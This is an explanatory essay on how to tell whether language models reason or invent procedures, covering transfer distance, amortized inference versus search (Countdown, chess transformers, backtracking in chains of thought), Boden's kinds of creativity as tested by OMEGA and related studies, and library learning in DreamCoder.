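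This study also fixed a measure of distance in advance. The measure scores two problems by how closely their step times match (weighted 0.4) and how closely the connections between their steps match (weighted 0.6). For a model trained on plain language and tested on graphs, accuracy had a correlation of 0.148 with the similarity of the closest practice problems and 0.124 with the number of fairly similar problems. A correlation of 0.148 accounts for about 2% of the variation, so distance had very little to do with which problems the model solved.

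The researchers contrast their models with people, who can carry a procedure over to a new form after minimal exposure. However, the radiation experiments suggest that most people need a hint to do this.

Translating a problem also changes its wording while keeping its steps. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports that models do worse on mathematical word problems in structurally distant languages. But models also tend to split words in those languages into more tokens, and this splitting is so closely correlated with structural distance (0.8) that either could be the cause.

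*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested whether models could write logical proofs in an unfamiliar notation. The notation, NDL, is a simple formal language that fits in a short prompt. A program checked every step of the proofs but allowed small errors of form. GPT-4.1 scored 35% on a basic proof-writing task in NDL, compared with 87.6% on MATH 500, a common set of mathematics problems. DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% on the NDL task and 91.5% on MATH 500, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94% and 91%.

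The notation was presumably new to all three models, yet one of them did no worse with it. So distance from familiar material doesn't determine the result unless we also consider the solver. Gemini may have had more practice with formal logic, which would put NDL nearer to what it had learned, but outsiders can't check this. The task also differs from MATH 500 in more than notation, because it asks for a whole proof and not just an answer. Many models wrote proofs containing faulty steps that they rejected when shown those steps in isolation. Like the students with the fortress story, they failed to do in one setting what they could do in another.

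None of these results concerns the strongest models of late 2026, but a design from October of that year is worth repeating with them. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) kept the test the same and changed only the training. One small model scored 65% on puzzles with large grids after training on large grids, but 24.3% after training on small ones, a difference that the difficulty of the test can't explain. Two of the three models also lost much less when trained on large grids and tested on small ones than the other way round, as one would expect if the distance between two kinds of puzzle depends on which one was learned first.

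### A slope or a drop

Even with a good measure of distance, a gradual decline in average accuracy would not show that there are only degrees of distance. A pupil who knows the method for ax + b = c finds 48,317x + 5 = 2 little harder than 3x + 5 = 2, apart from the arithmetic, but may get every problem like 3(x + 5) = 2 wrong. Her accuracy stays level until the problems go beyond her method, and then it drops. If a hundred pupils know methods that cover different ranges of problems, each pupil's accuracy drops sharply at a different point, and the class average declines gradually.

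In the radiation results, distance seems to have changed how many people found the solution much more than how much of it each person found. Of the participants who got the fortress story and the hint, 57% gave the complete solution, 19% gave part of it, and 24% gave none of it.

Barman and colleagues also report a sudden drop in performance, in their case on long additions. The models seem to have had a method that worked up to a definite length, though a much shorter one than the method their trainers intended could handle.

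## The view that the boundary lies between stored answers and search

A solver whose learned methods don't cover a problem can still use explicit search, which means generating candidate solutions and testing them after meeting the problem. For example, someone who has no method for making 19 from 11, 14, 40 and 97 can try one combination after another until they find (97 − 40)/(14 − 11). On the search view, reasoning begins with this kind of search. An answer that comes directly from a learned mapping doesn't count as reasoning, however good it is, because the solver did the work for it earlier.

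The view has a precedent in psychology, where dual-process theories distinguish fast, automatic intuition from slow, deliberate reasoning. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) compares a neural network's immediate choice of move to intuition and a search through possible moves to deliberate reasoning.

### Paying in advance

The fast kind of answer is called amortized inference. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) describes it as doing computation at the start so that many later questions need little. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) argues that people do this too. Most algorithms for working out probabilities have no memory, so answering the same question twice takes twice as much computation. But people who have struggled to see a dalmatian in a picture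 of black blotches recognise it instantly the next time.

In their experiments, an enemy is trying to bribe a hierarchy of officers. The general defects with probability 0.5, and every other officer defects with probability 0.7 if his superior defects and 0.3 if not. If both subordinates of an officer have defected, the chance that he has too is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), about 84%. Someone who has worked this out can reuse it to find the chance that the officer's superior has defected, which is 0.84 × 0.7 + 0.16 × 0.3, about 64%.

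People who met the simpler question first seemed to reuse their answer when they reached the harder one. Their answers to the two questions were correlated (0.28), and in a second experiment they also answered the harder question faster than a similar question that offered nothing to reuse. The group that met the questions in the opposite order showed neither effect. The differences between the groups only just reached statistical significance, so this is modest evidence.

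Reusing an old result helps only if the new question contains the old one. A neural network can go further and learn a mapping that covers questions nobody has asked it, as *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (2016) explains. Let x be what the solver observes, z what it wants to know, and p(z | x) the correct probabilities for z given x, known as the posterior. The network outputs its own probabilities q(z | x; φ), where φ stands for its internal numbers. Training looks for the φ that minimises

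the average over many x of KL[q(z | x; φ) ‖ p(z | x)].

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q is from p and is zero when they agree. Training may take weeks, but each new x then requires only one evaluation of q.

The network has to use the same φ for every question, so its answer to any particular one may be worse than it could be. Cremer and colleagues gave this loss a name, the amortization gap, in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018):

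amortization gap = KL[q(z | x; φ) ‖ p(z | x)] − KL[q*(z) ‖ p(z | x)],

where q* is the best answer of the permitted form for this x alone. The last term is the approximation gap, the error that remains when even the best answer of that form is too simple. Suppose a network puts the officer's chance of having defected at 75% instead of 84%. It could have output any percentage, so there is no approximation gap, and the whole error is due to amortization.

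A solver can shrink the amortization gap by doing more work on each question. For example, *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) mentions starting from the network's guess and improving it step by step. This is a good reason to take the search view seriously, because a solver may need to do more than evaluate its learned mapping to reach some levels of accuracy.

### The price of a Countdown puzzle

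Countdown, the number puzzle that Park and colleagues used to study composition, is simple enough to calculate what storing and searching cost. Suppose the solver has n different numbers and must use them all. It can put them in n! orders, bracket them in Catalan(n − 1) ways, and choose one of four operations in each of n − 1 places. That gives at most

n! × Catalan(n − 1) × 4^(n − 1)

expressions. The Catalan number is 5 for four numbers and 42 for six, so there are 24 × 5 × 64 = 7,680 expressions with four numbers and 720 × 42 × 1,024 = 30,965,760 with six.

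The alternative to searching is a table of answers. To cover every choice of four numbers from 1 to 100, with repeats allowed, the table needs 4,421,275 rows per target. Six numbers need about 1.6 billion. Looking up a row takes almost no time, but somebody has to fill in the table first. If each row takes a full search, the four-number table saves work only for a solver that will face more than 4.4 million puzzles.

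Storing answers makes much more sense for the television show that the puzzle comes from. *(The Final) Countdown* (Alliot, 2015) reports that the show's 24 number tiles allow only 13,243 different draws of six. Alliot's program searched all of them in 160 seconds, so a complete table for the show would take little computing time to make.

A learned mapping falls between stored answers and search, since it needs neither a row for every puzzle nor a search. But *Seemingly Simple Planning Problems are Computationally Challenging* proves that Countdown is NP-complete when the number of inputs can grow. It therefore belongs to a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. If no such method exists, as most computer scientists believe, a network of reasonable size that answers in one pass will fail on some large puzzles, however it is trained.

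How long a search takes also depends on what the searcher knows. Hutton's *The countdown problem* begins with a program that tries every expression that uses some or all of the given numbers. The numbers 1, 3, 7, 10, 25 and 50 give 33,665,406 expressions, but under 14% of them follow his rules, which forbid fractions and numbers below 1. Hutton then had the program discard forbidden parts of expressions early, treat 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 as the same, and never multiply or divide by 1. These changes cut the time to find every way to make 765 from 114 seconds to less than one.

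Hutton's shortcuts lose no solutions apart from trivial variants, but some other shortcuts do. Alliot describes a program from around 1980 that worked backwards from the target, adding or subtracting one number and then dividing by another. With six numbers it needed at most 8,775 trial divisions, while a plain exhaustive search may need 2,764,800 operations. But the program could never find 31 × 29 = 899 from 1, 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7, because that solution requires building 31 and 29 separately before multiplying them.

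### Turning search into intuition and back

A solver can also learn from its earlier searches how to guide later ones. Anthony and colleagues did this for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Their search method, Monte Carlo tree search, simulates thousands of continuations from the current position and spends more of them on moves that have gone well so far. A network learns to predict which moves the search favours, and the next search uses those predictions to choose which moves to try. The improved search then supplies better moves for the network to learn from. They call this loop expert iteration.

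The network learned a surprising amount of what the search could do. After training on 400,000 positions, it won 87 of 162 games, without running any simulations, against the search it had imitated, which used 10,000 per move. A search guided by the network won 97% of games against the unguided version. Consulting the network made the search about half as fast, but the lost speed mattered little, since doubling the number of simulations in an unguided search produced a win rate of only 56%.

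AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learned from a similar loop. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional program it beat. AlphaZero searched less than Stockfish but had learned to choose better which positions to examine.

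### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network can learn to reproduce the results of a search without searching. They had the chess program Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in positions from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would take one copy of the program 8,864 days. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these evaluations. To play, the transformer scores each legal move and chooses the best, without considering the opponent's replies.

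The chess model reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and fully solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Recall can't explain the puzzle result, because only 1.33% of the starting positions were in the training data. So a learned mapping can correctly answer many problems that weren't in its training data, and calling its output a "stored answer" is misleading.

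The transformer was still weaker than the version of Stockfish that had supplied the evaluations. In a tournament between programs, it got a rating of 2299, compared with 2711 for Stockfish. With a difference of 400 points, the weaker player can expect to score about one point in every eleven games. Part of the difference may have a cause other than the lack of search, since the transformer's input is only the current position and it can't easily avoid draws by repetition. But adding search to the networks of two other programs raised their ratings by hundreds of points. In the table, the policy network suggests a move directly, and the value network evaluates positions.

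| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

The transformer arguably does search, but only one move deep. It generates every legal move, usually about thirty, scores each one, and picks the best. This probably isn't what makes it strong, since Leela's policy network plays about as well without doing it.

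A network might also search internally, in a way that its moves don't reveal. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues looked for signs of this in Leela's network. They altered its internal activity for individual squares, switched off some of its components, and tried to read future moves from its internal activity. They concluded that in many tactical positions, the network's choice of move depends partly on moves that would come later. They examined only one line of play per position and did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search.

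Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that a chess network considers alternative lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences can override the look-ahead, so a network may look ahead correctly and still play a different move. If these findings are right, a network can search within a single pass.

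### How much fits into one pass

The fixed number of layers in a network limits how deep a search can go in a single pass. Each layer processes all the tokens at once but depends on the output of the layer below, so a pass can do many computations in parallel but only a limited number of sequential steps.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this precise in the early 2020s. They proved that if a transformer's internal numbers have limited precision, a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which contains what circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can compute. Most specialists believe that this class excludes some tasks that sound easy. One is tracking five cups in a row through a long list of swaps, such as "first and third" and then "second and fifth". A child can do this by carrying out the swaps one by one, but if the specialists are right, no fixed number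 of layers lets a transformer do it in a single pass for lists of every length.

With a chain of thought, the model can write down the order of the cups after each swap, so it has to work out only one swap at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed how the added power depends on the number of written steps. If that number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the steps add little power. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can handle tasks like tracking the cups through any number of swaps. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for a practical computation.

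These theorems concern what a transformer could compute with suitable internal numbers. They don't guarantee that training finds those numbers. Because they are about inputs of unlimited length, they also don't rule out a network with many layers getting every list of twenty swaps right in one pass.

The cups example doesn't fit the search view well. The model is running a known procedure with many steps, so it isn't recalling an answer, and it isn't searching either, because there are no candidates to choose between. An improvement from writing a chain of thought therefore isn't enough by itself to show that the model searched.

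### Is a chain of thought a search?

Some chains of thought have the form of a search, in which the model tries something, detects that it fails and goes back. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) defines backtracking as a move from the current state of a solution to an earlier one. Researchers have often trained models to write like this. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) lists several systems that learned from written records of search algorithms, and *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) describes one such set of records for six-number Countdown, with an explicit BACK step.

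A model could copy the form of a search without benefiting much from it. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, tested this with small models trained from scratch on four-number Countdown. One model learned from records of depth-first search, including all the dead ends. Depth-first search follows each line of attempts to its end before going back to try another. Another model learned only from correct solutions. When tested, the first model wrote out one long search, while the second made many short, independent attempts and was counted as successful if any was right.

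The model that had learned only from solutions consistently did better when both models used the same amount of computation. The searching model had learned the algorithm's inefficiencies and tended to make many mistakes on the same puzzles as the algorithm. The other model needed fewer than ten attempts for most of the puzzles it solved. Making the models larger helped only the one trained on solutions, apparently because the searching model was already close to the limit set by the records, in which the algorithm had solved only 57% of the puzzles.

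Writing out every step also seems to have been unnecessary. When Qin and colleagues removed one intermediate step from each line of the recorded searches, a model trained on the shortened records did about as well as the model trained on solutions. It could evidently do the missing step without writing it down.

On hard Sudoku puzzles, with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in, the searching model did better. Qin and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to the depth of the search. A four-number Countdown puzzle takes only three operations, so starting again loses little work, but restarting a Sudoku discards dozens of correct entries along with the wrong one.

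RL then changed the two Countdown models in opposite ways. The searching model's accuracy rose to nearly 70%, well above that of the algorithm it had copied, and its searches became less like the algorithm's, so it was no longer only imitating the records. The other model now solved just over 40% of the puzzles at the first attempt, but before RL it could already solve all of these within 64 attempts. In effect, RL had amortized the model's own search, training it to give at the first attempt answers it had previously needed repeated sampling to find. Its attempts also became so alike that making many of them no longer helped much.

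Both of Qin's methods count as search on a broad definition, since making many independent attempts is also generating and testing. But when a model makes its attempts in a single text, later ones can use the earlier failures. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) treats the model's initial tendencies as a prior, a set of probabilities over possible solutions, and its comments on a failed attempt as evidence that changes them. In the earlier puzzle, for example, the comment "97 − 40 = 57, and 57 is 3 × 19" gives the solver a reason to look for a 3, which it can get from 14 − 11. The comment "That didn't work, let me try again" has the form of backtracking but adds almost no information about where the solution is.

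A model may not need words to search. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied a transformer that deliberates in its internal states before answering multiple-choice questions, and decoded which answer it favoured at each step. It typically spread its probability over several options before settling on a front-runner, but on 32% of questions it then switched to another option. Accuracy on those questions was 34% higher than on the rest. Exploration also became 54% shorter when the researchers replaced the wrong options with implausible ones, as one would expect if the model was weighing them. However, the model was given the options, which made the task easier than if it had to think of them itself.

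So at least some models search in writing. It is hard to tell how far this applies to the strongest commercial models, because their developers often hide the full chain of thought. The puzzles in Qin's study are also unusually well suited to search because, like ARC tasks, they let the solver check its candidates. When a model can't check its candidates, its judgment of them will largely be a learned mapping.

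### Search as a procedure

Search and storage are usually mixed, even in simple programs. Alliot's exhaustive program took 26 seconds instead of 160 when it kept a record of the sets of numbers it had already explored, although a record too large for the processor's fast memory made it slower than keeping none. In Hex, the learned part of the system did more for its strength than extra searching did. The distinction is still useful, because limiting the work a solver does after it receives a problem makes it possible to measure how much of its accuracy comes from that work.

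But this measurement doesn't show where reasoning falls among the four levels. Like guessing and checking, depth-first search is itself a procedure, so a person who learned it from a textbook and applies it to a new puzzle is retrieving it. If search is reasoning, this routine exercise is reasoning. Meanwhile, an experienced player may immediately see an arrangement of operations she has never used before. She may have composed something new without any search that she is aware of, but on this view, she did not reason.

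Long calculations raise a similar difficulty. A pupil who adds two fifty-digit numbers does nearly all the work after seeing them, but she follows a fixed method and tries no alternatives. A defender of the search view can say she isn't reasoning. That is plausible for addition, but less plausible for a student who works through a long proof by a method that leaves her no choices. If the defender counts both tasks as reasoning because they take many steps, search is no longer the criterion.

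It also matters what the solver is searching for. Someone who solves 3x + 5 = 2 by trying values of x gets only an answer. Someone who tries dividing first and then tries subtracting first is also generating and testing, but her candidates are methods, and she can keep the one that works.

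## The view that reasoning divides as creativity does: combining, exploring, transforming

A solver can search for a method or for a change in the rules about which methods are allowed, and the search view treats both alike. In her theory of creativity, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished searching under fixed rules from changing the rules. Some AI researchers now apply her distinctions to reasoning and ask which of her kinds of creativity a model is capable of.

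### Boden's three kinds

*Creativity and artificial intelligence* (Boden, 1998) distinguishes combinational, exploratory and transformational creativity. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as poetic images and analogies do. For example, someone adding the numbers from 1 to 4 can draw them as a staircase with columns 1, 2, 3 and 4 squares high. Two of these staircases fit together into a rectangle of 4 by 5 squares, so the sum is half of 20. The same picture gives n(n + 1)/2 for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n.

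Exploratory creativity takes place within a conceptual space, a style of thinking with rules about what belongs to it. The explorer finds things that the rules always allowed but she had not come across. For instance, the quadratic formula gets the solutions of an equation from its coefficients (the numbers in front of the powers of x) using only the four operations of arithmetic and roots. In the sixteenth century, mathematicians looked for and found formulas of the same kind for equations with x³ and x⁴.

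Transformational creativity changes the rules of the space, so that ideas it used to exclude become possible. Mathematicians kept looking for a formula that would solve fifth-degree equations using only arithmetic and roots until Paolo Ruffini claimed in 1799 that none existed. Niels Henrik Abel gave a complete proof in 1824. For example, x⁵ + x = 3 has a solution of about 1.133, but arithmetic and roots can't express it exactly. Around 1835, George Jerrard allowed one more operation, which takes a number a and returns the x for which x⁵ + x = a. Together with arithmetic and roots, this operation can solve every fifth-degree equation.

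The new operation just gives the solution a name, which may look like cheating, but the square root of 2 is also just a name for the positive solution of x² = 2. Jerrard's operation also helps solve many equations that look nothing like x⁵ + x = a.

Boden regards exploration and transformation as closely linked and more like each other than like combination, but she ranks transformation highest. According to *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010), the deepest creativity is having a thought that one's existing conceptual spaces had made impossible.

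### New to the person, new in history

Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. Either sort can come from combining, exploring or transforming. A pupil who knows only the numbers from zero upwards will find 3x + 5 = 2 impossible, because she can't take 5 from 2. If it occurs to her to count below zero, she has transformed her space of numbers, even though others had the same idea many centuries ago.

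The four levels concern what is new to the solver. For a person, this is usually a fairer standard than historical novelty, but it is hard to apply to a language model, since outsiders seldom know which methods it has learned. Historical novelty can then serve as evidence, because a model can't have learned a method from text if nobody had written it down. A method that has been in print for centuries may still be new to a particular model, but that is much harder to show.

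### Transformation as a search for rules

Boden described her three kinds in words. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, began to formalize them so that people could compare creative systems in detail. Wiggins and Forth (2018) later used the framework to discuss music composed by algorithm. Its main parts, with the search for formulas as the example, are:

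- a universe U of everything one could consider, here all formulas with any operations whatever
- rules R that bound the conceptual space, here "use only the coefficients, arithmetic and roots"
- rules T for moving from the ideas one has to new ones, for example "substitute something for x that makes a term disappear"
- rules E for evaluating an idea, here "does the formula give a solution?"

Exploration keeps R fixed and uses T to look for members of the space that satisfy E. It can fail because the space contains no such member, as with equations of the fifth degree. Better searching could not have helped there, and the remedy is to change R. Exploration can also fail because T never leads to a solution that the space does contain. For example, the old Countdown program that worked backwards from the target missed some solutions that the rules of the game allow. In such cases it is enough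 to change T.

According to Wiggins, transforming one space means exploring another, whose members are sets of rules. R and T are written in some language, and all the sets of rules one could write in that language form another universe. One can explore this universe like any other, with upper-level rules for deciding which sets of rules are acceptable, getting from one set to the next, and evaluating them. For example, a searcher might start from arithmetic and roots, add one operation at a time, and check whether the enlarged space contains a formula for solving fifth-degree equations.

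If this is right, transformation needs no special faculty beyond search. It also doesn't escape Carroll's regress, because a solver needs other rules to change its rules. The upper-level search may still be far harder in practice, because judging a new operation requires exploring the space it opens, whereas one can test a formula by putting in a few numbers.

The two kinds of search also differ in what they can reach. A solver that only combines arithmetic and roots can't find an exact solution of x⁵ + x = 3, however many attempts it makes, because Abel's proof rules it out, but a solver that can add operations may find one quickly.

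But whether a step counts as a transformation depends on how we describe the space. If the old rules had said "arithmetic, and the solution of any standard equation", Jerrard would have been exploring. This hardly matters for formulas, because mathematicians had agreed on the rules long before. But nobody has written down the rules that bound what a given language model can produce, so we can't tell from its answer alone whether it has gone outside them.

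Boden's kinds don't match the four levels either. The child who works out the "undo" method for ax + b = c invents a procedure without breaking any rule of arithmetic, so invention can be exploration.

### Boden's typology as a mathematics test

*OMEGA*, published in June 2025, turned the typology into a test for language models. Its researchers wrote 40 problem generators, which are templates that a program fills in and solves. They cover arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry, and logic and puzzles, with several levels of difficulty. The researchers then made three kinds of test:

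- In exploratory tests, the problems come from the same template as the training problems but are harder. One example is to count the rectangles in a regular twelve-sided figure after practice on an eight-sided one.
- In compositional tests, a problem needs two skills that the model has practised only separately.
- In transformative tests, a problem looks like the training problems, but the practised tactic fails or becomes very laborious.

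The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model. For each test, the researchers trained it with RL on 1,000 problems from the two lowest difficulty levels. The exploratory tests used problems from the third level. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Test | Change on the practised kind | Change on the new kind |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, harder | +61 | +53 |
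| Geometry, harder | +31 | +8 |
| Polygon rotation and letter patterns, combined | nearly +70 and +16 | +15 |
| Rank of a matrix, new tactic needed | +56 | −30 |

The logic puzzles ask the solver to match people with attributes such as houses and birthdays, using clues such as "Eric lives to the left of Holly's child". The model solved 30% of them before training. Its large gain on harder puzzles suggests that it had learned a method that works beyond the sizes it practised. But this was the best case. Practice at finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers raised accuracy at the third level only from 6% to 10%. Accuracy at the fifth level stayed at 3%, even when the practice included the first four levels.

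On most of the combined problems, the model improved little or not at all. After practising greatest common divisors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials, it was no better at finding the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. (These factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1.) The largest gain the researchers highlighted was the 15 points in the table. It shrank to 5 or 2 points when they replaced one of the two practised skills with a related one, and disappeared when they replaced both, so practising the parts probably did help a little.

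On the transformative problems, accuracy was usually under 20% before training and often 0% after it. One set, about circles, improved by 10 points, but each set had only 20 to 50 problems, so that is a gain of two to five problems. The researchers read the solutions and found that the model was still using the old tactic on the few problems simple enough for it. They conclude that RL struggles to produce new ways of reasoning.

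### Selecting a tactic or inventing one

That conclusion depends on whether the transformative problems need a new way of reasoning. In one of them, the solver practices on cubic equations that can be solved by testing a list of fractions, then has to solve x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0. Substituting x = t − 2/t makes most of the terms cancel, leaving t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, which is a quadratic equation in t⁵. It gives t⁵ = 8, so x is the fifth root of 8 minus the fifth root of 4, about 0.196.

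This trick is clever but old, and mathematicians name it after Abraham de Moivre, who died in 1754. It uses only arithmetic and roots, so in Boden's terms, whoever finds it is exploring the space that Jerrard had to enlarge.

Other items are more ordinary. One asks how many n-letter words can be formed from n − 1 copies each of a, b and c. The easy way is to count all 3ⁿ strings and subtract the 3 that repeat a single letter, a kind of subtraction that students of combinatorics learn early. Another asks how many paths lead through a 10 by 10 grid, moving only right or up, when a wall leaves a single gap. The intended insight is that the paths differ only in the height of their first move to the right, so there are 10. But the routine method, which adds up the number of ways to reach each cell from its neighbours, gives the same answer with more work.

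These problems require the solver to switch from one tactic to another. In Wiggins's framework, this changes T, the way of moving through the space, but not R. A solver that already knows the second tactic only has to select it. Qwen's training text very likely included all of these tactics, though outsiders can't say how well the model learned them.

The results on the matrix problems suggest that selection was at least part of the trouble. The model solved about 70% of the transformative matrix problems before RL and about 40% afterwards. It evidently already had some way of solving them, and RL made it use that way less.

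The training also gave the model no reason to change tactics, because all 1,000 practice problems rewarded the familiar one. A pupil who had spent a month testing fractions as solutions to cubic equations would probably not think of de Moivre's substitution either. The near-zero scores therefore show that practicing one tactic doesn't teach the model another. They are little evidence of what RL would do if the practice problems themselves required something new. DELTA, the successor to this test, examines that question.

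The other two axes also differ from Boden's kinds. Her explorer comes up with new ideas within a style, whereas a model that passes an exploratory test may be running a stored procedure on a larger problem. Of the four levels, this is the closest to retrieval. Some of the problems meant to combine two skills barely need both. In one, a circle of radius 4 moves with its centre on the curve y = x², starting from the origin, and the question is when it first rests on the x-axis. This happens when the centre is at height 4, so the solver only has to solve x² = 4.

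The researchers also tested four stronger models from early 2025 without training them further: DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini. Their accuracy was nearly perfect on the easiest problems and fell towards zero as the problems grew. On one family of problems, which asks how many ways letters can be distributed among boxes, the models failed every problem at the sixth level even with many attempts, although a standard algorithm solved one of these by working through only 36 intermediate states.

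In DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to matrix problems, the share of the text that did any calculating fell from about 65% on the easiest problems to under 40% on the hardest, and guesses about the answer took its place. The calculations it did write were more accurate on the hard problems, so slips in arithmetic were not the main cause of its failures. It seems to have been able to carry out the procedure but often didn't. Models have improved so much since then, as the ARC scores show, that these results may no longer hold.

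### People and models combining ideas

The revised version of *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) compares a much more recent set of 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with 75 people recruited online. Each task starts from two things picked at random. Association requires linking them by a chain of facts. Analogy requires finding a pattern of relations that both share and using it to invent something. Blending requires finding an abstract description that fits both, then merging them into a new concept.

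Given a blue whale and a mattress, for example, Claude Fable 5 compared the barnacles on the whale's skin to the dust mites in a mattress cover. A vacuum cleaner removes the mites, so the model proposed, by analogy, a drone that grooms whales.

| Task | Valid answers, models | Valid answers, people |
|---|---|---|
| Association | 59.0% | 22.1% |
| Analogy | 53.4% | 32.9% |
| Blending | 43.4% | 12.8% |

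People scored below nearly every model on each task. Some of this gap must come from knowledge, because a chain counts only if every link is true. One model, for example, got from the radio to the Milky Way through a song about Van Gogh and the swirls in *The Starry Night*. People also got zero for any item they skipped. Language models judged the answers, and when the three that judged analogies and blends were unanimous, human judges agreed with them 75% of the time. The participants weren't scientists or artists, who might have done better.

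Nearly all of the models' difficulty in blending was in finding a description that fits both concepts. For photosynthesis and bread, Claude Fable 5.1 proposed a porous mass of carbohydrate with air pockets made by living gas exchange, which fits bread but not photosynthesis. When models found a valid description, they produced a coherent new concept 97.1% of the time.

These results don't conflict with the poor scores on combined mathematics problems, partly because the models differ and partly because the tasks do. Almost any true and surprising link will do in an association task, whereas a mathematics problem has one answer, and the solver has to get both skills and the connection between them right. Combining ideas in Boden's sense is therefore less constrained than composing procedures, and a model could be good at the first and bad at the second.

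The study also shows that historical novelty is hard to establish. About one in five of the models' 2,070 inventions shared at least two properties with another model's invention for the same pair. Schapiro and colleagues place their test somewhere between personal and historical creativity, because they chose pairs with no known connection but can't guarantee that nobody had connected them before.

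### Telling a model to change the rules

Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2025), in *Universe of Thoughts*, wrote a separate procedure for each of Boden's three kinds of creativity and had language models follow it. In the combinational procedure, the model looks for a distant problem with a similar function, extracts the mechanism that solves it, and transfers that mechanism. In the exploratory one, the model starts from a known solution and repeatedly proposes variations under the same rules. In the transformational one, the model divides the conditions of the problem into fixed requirements and assumptions that may change, replaces some of the assumptions, and looks for solutions. It keeps a change only if the original problem and its main difficulty remain. The transformational procedure closely resembles the search for rules that Wiggins described, and it shows that one can write such a search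 as ordinary instructions.

With GPT-4o, the transformational procedure did best on two design problems, about traffic on a one-lane bridge and electricity prices. The combinational procedure did relatively well on a looser problem about bringing social groups together. With Qwen3-14B, the exploratory procedure ranked first of seven methods at proposing scientific hypotheses on 100 tasks. It won 32.7% of its comparisons, and the next method won 25.5%. With win rates this low, close to half of all comparisons must have been ties.

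Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani conclude that each kind of creativity suits a different kind of task. This is plausible, since a task that fixes most of its rules leaves little room to change them, but the evidence is limited. The design problems had only ten answers per method, and the hypothesis tasks used a different model and were scored differently.

The model's failures show that it could propose a new rule more easily than it could work under one. It often found a good analogy but lost the analogy's mechanism when writing the final answer, or changed an assumption sensibly but didn't follow through on the consequences. Results improved considerably when the researchers made it spell out the mechanism and the consequences.

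In these experiments, the instructions also told the model that it was time to change an assumption, which resembles the hint about the fortress story. Mathematicians working on fifth-degree equations had no such hint, and most of them kept looking for a formula under the old rules for more than two centuries.

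## The view that inventing a procedure means adding to a library

Once Jerrard had defined his operation, mathematicians could use it as a single step, just as they used square roots. On the library view, a solver invents a procedure when it adds a reusable step like this to its library, the stock of things it can do without working them out again. Long solutions then become short. For example, a pupil who has stored the method for ax + b = c as one step can solve the pair 2x + 3y = 12 and x − y = 1 in four steps: substitute, simplify, solve, and substitute back.

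Computer scientists have written programs that do this. They call it library learning, because programmers keep reusable functions in collections known as libraries.

### How DreamCoder grows a library

The best-known of these programs is the one that Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) describe in *DreamCoder*. Each of its tasks consists of a few examples, such as some jumbled lists of numbers with their sorted versions, and DreamCoder has to write a program that fits them. It starts with a handful of primitives and repeats three steps, named after a loose analogy with sleep:

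- Wake: DreamCoder tries candidate programs on each task, the most promising first, and keeps up to five that work.
- Abstraction: it rewrites these solutions in equivalent forms, looks for pieces that several of them share, and adds the most useful pieces to the library as new functions.
- Dreaming: it trains a neural network to predict from a task's examples which functions the solution will need. Half of the practice tasks are ones it has already solved, and it makes up the rest by running random programs from its library. The network then guides the next search.

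The rewriting matters because shared pieces are often hidden. Suppose one solution doubles every number in a list and another subtracts 1 from every number. DreamCoder first writes both as programs that go through the list item by item. After the right rewriting, both contain "apply an operation to every item", which programmers call map. There are about 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite programs like these, and DreamCoder represents them all in a structure with about a million nodes.

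To decide which pieces to add, it uses description length. An ideal code spends −log₂ p bits on something with probability p, so probable programs are short ones. Among libraries L, DreamCoder looks for one that minimises

length of L + the sum, over solved tasks, of the length of the shortest rewritten solution using L.

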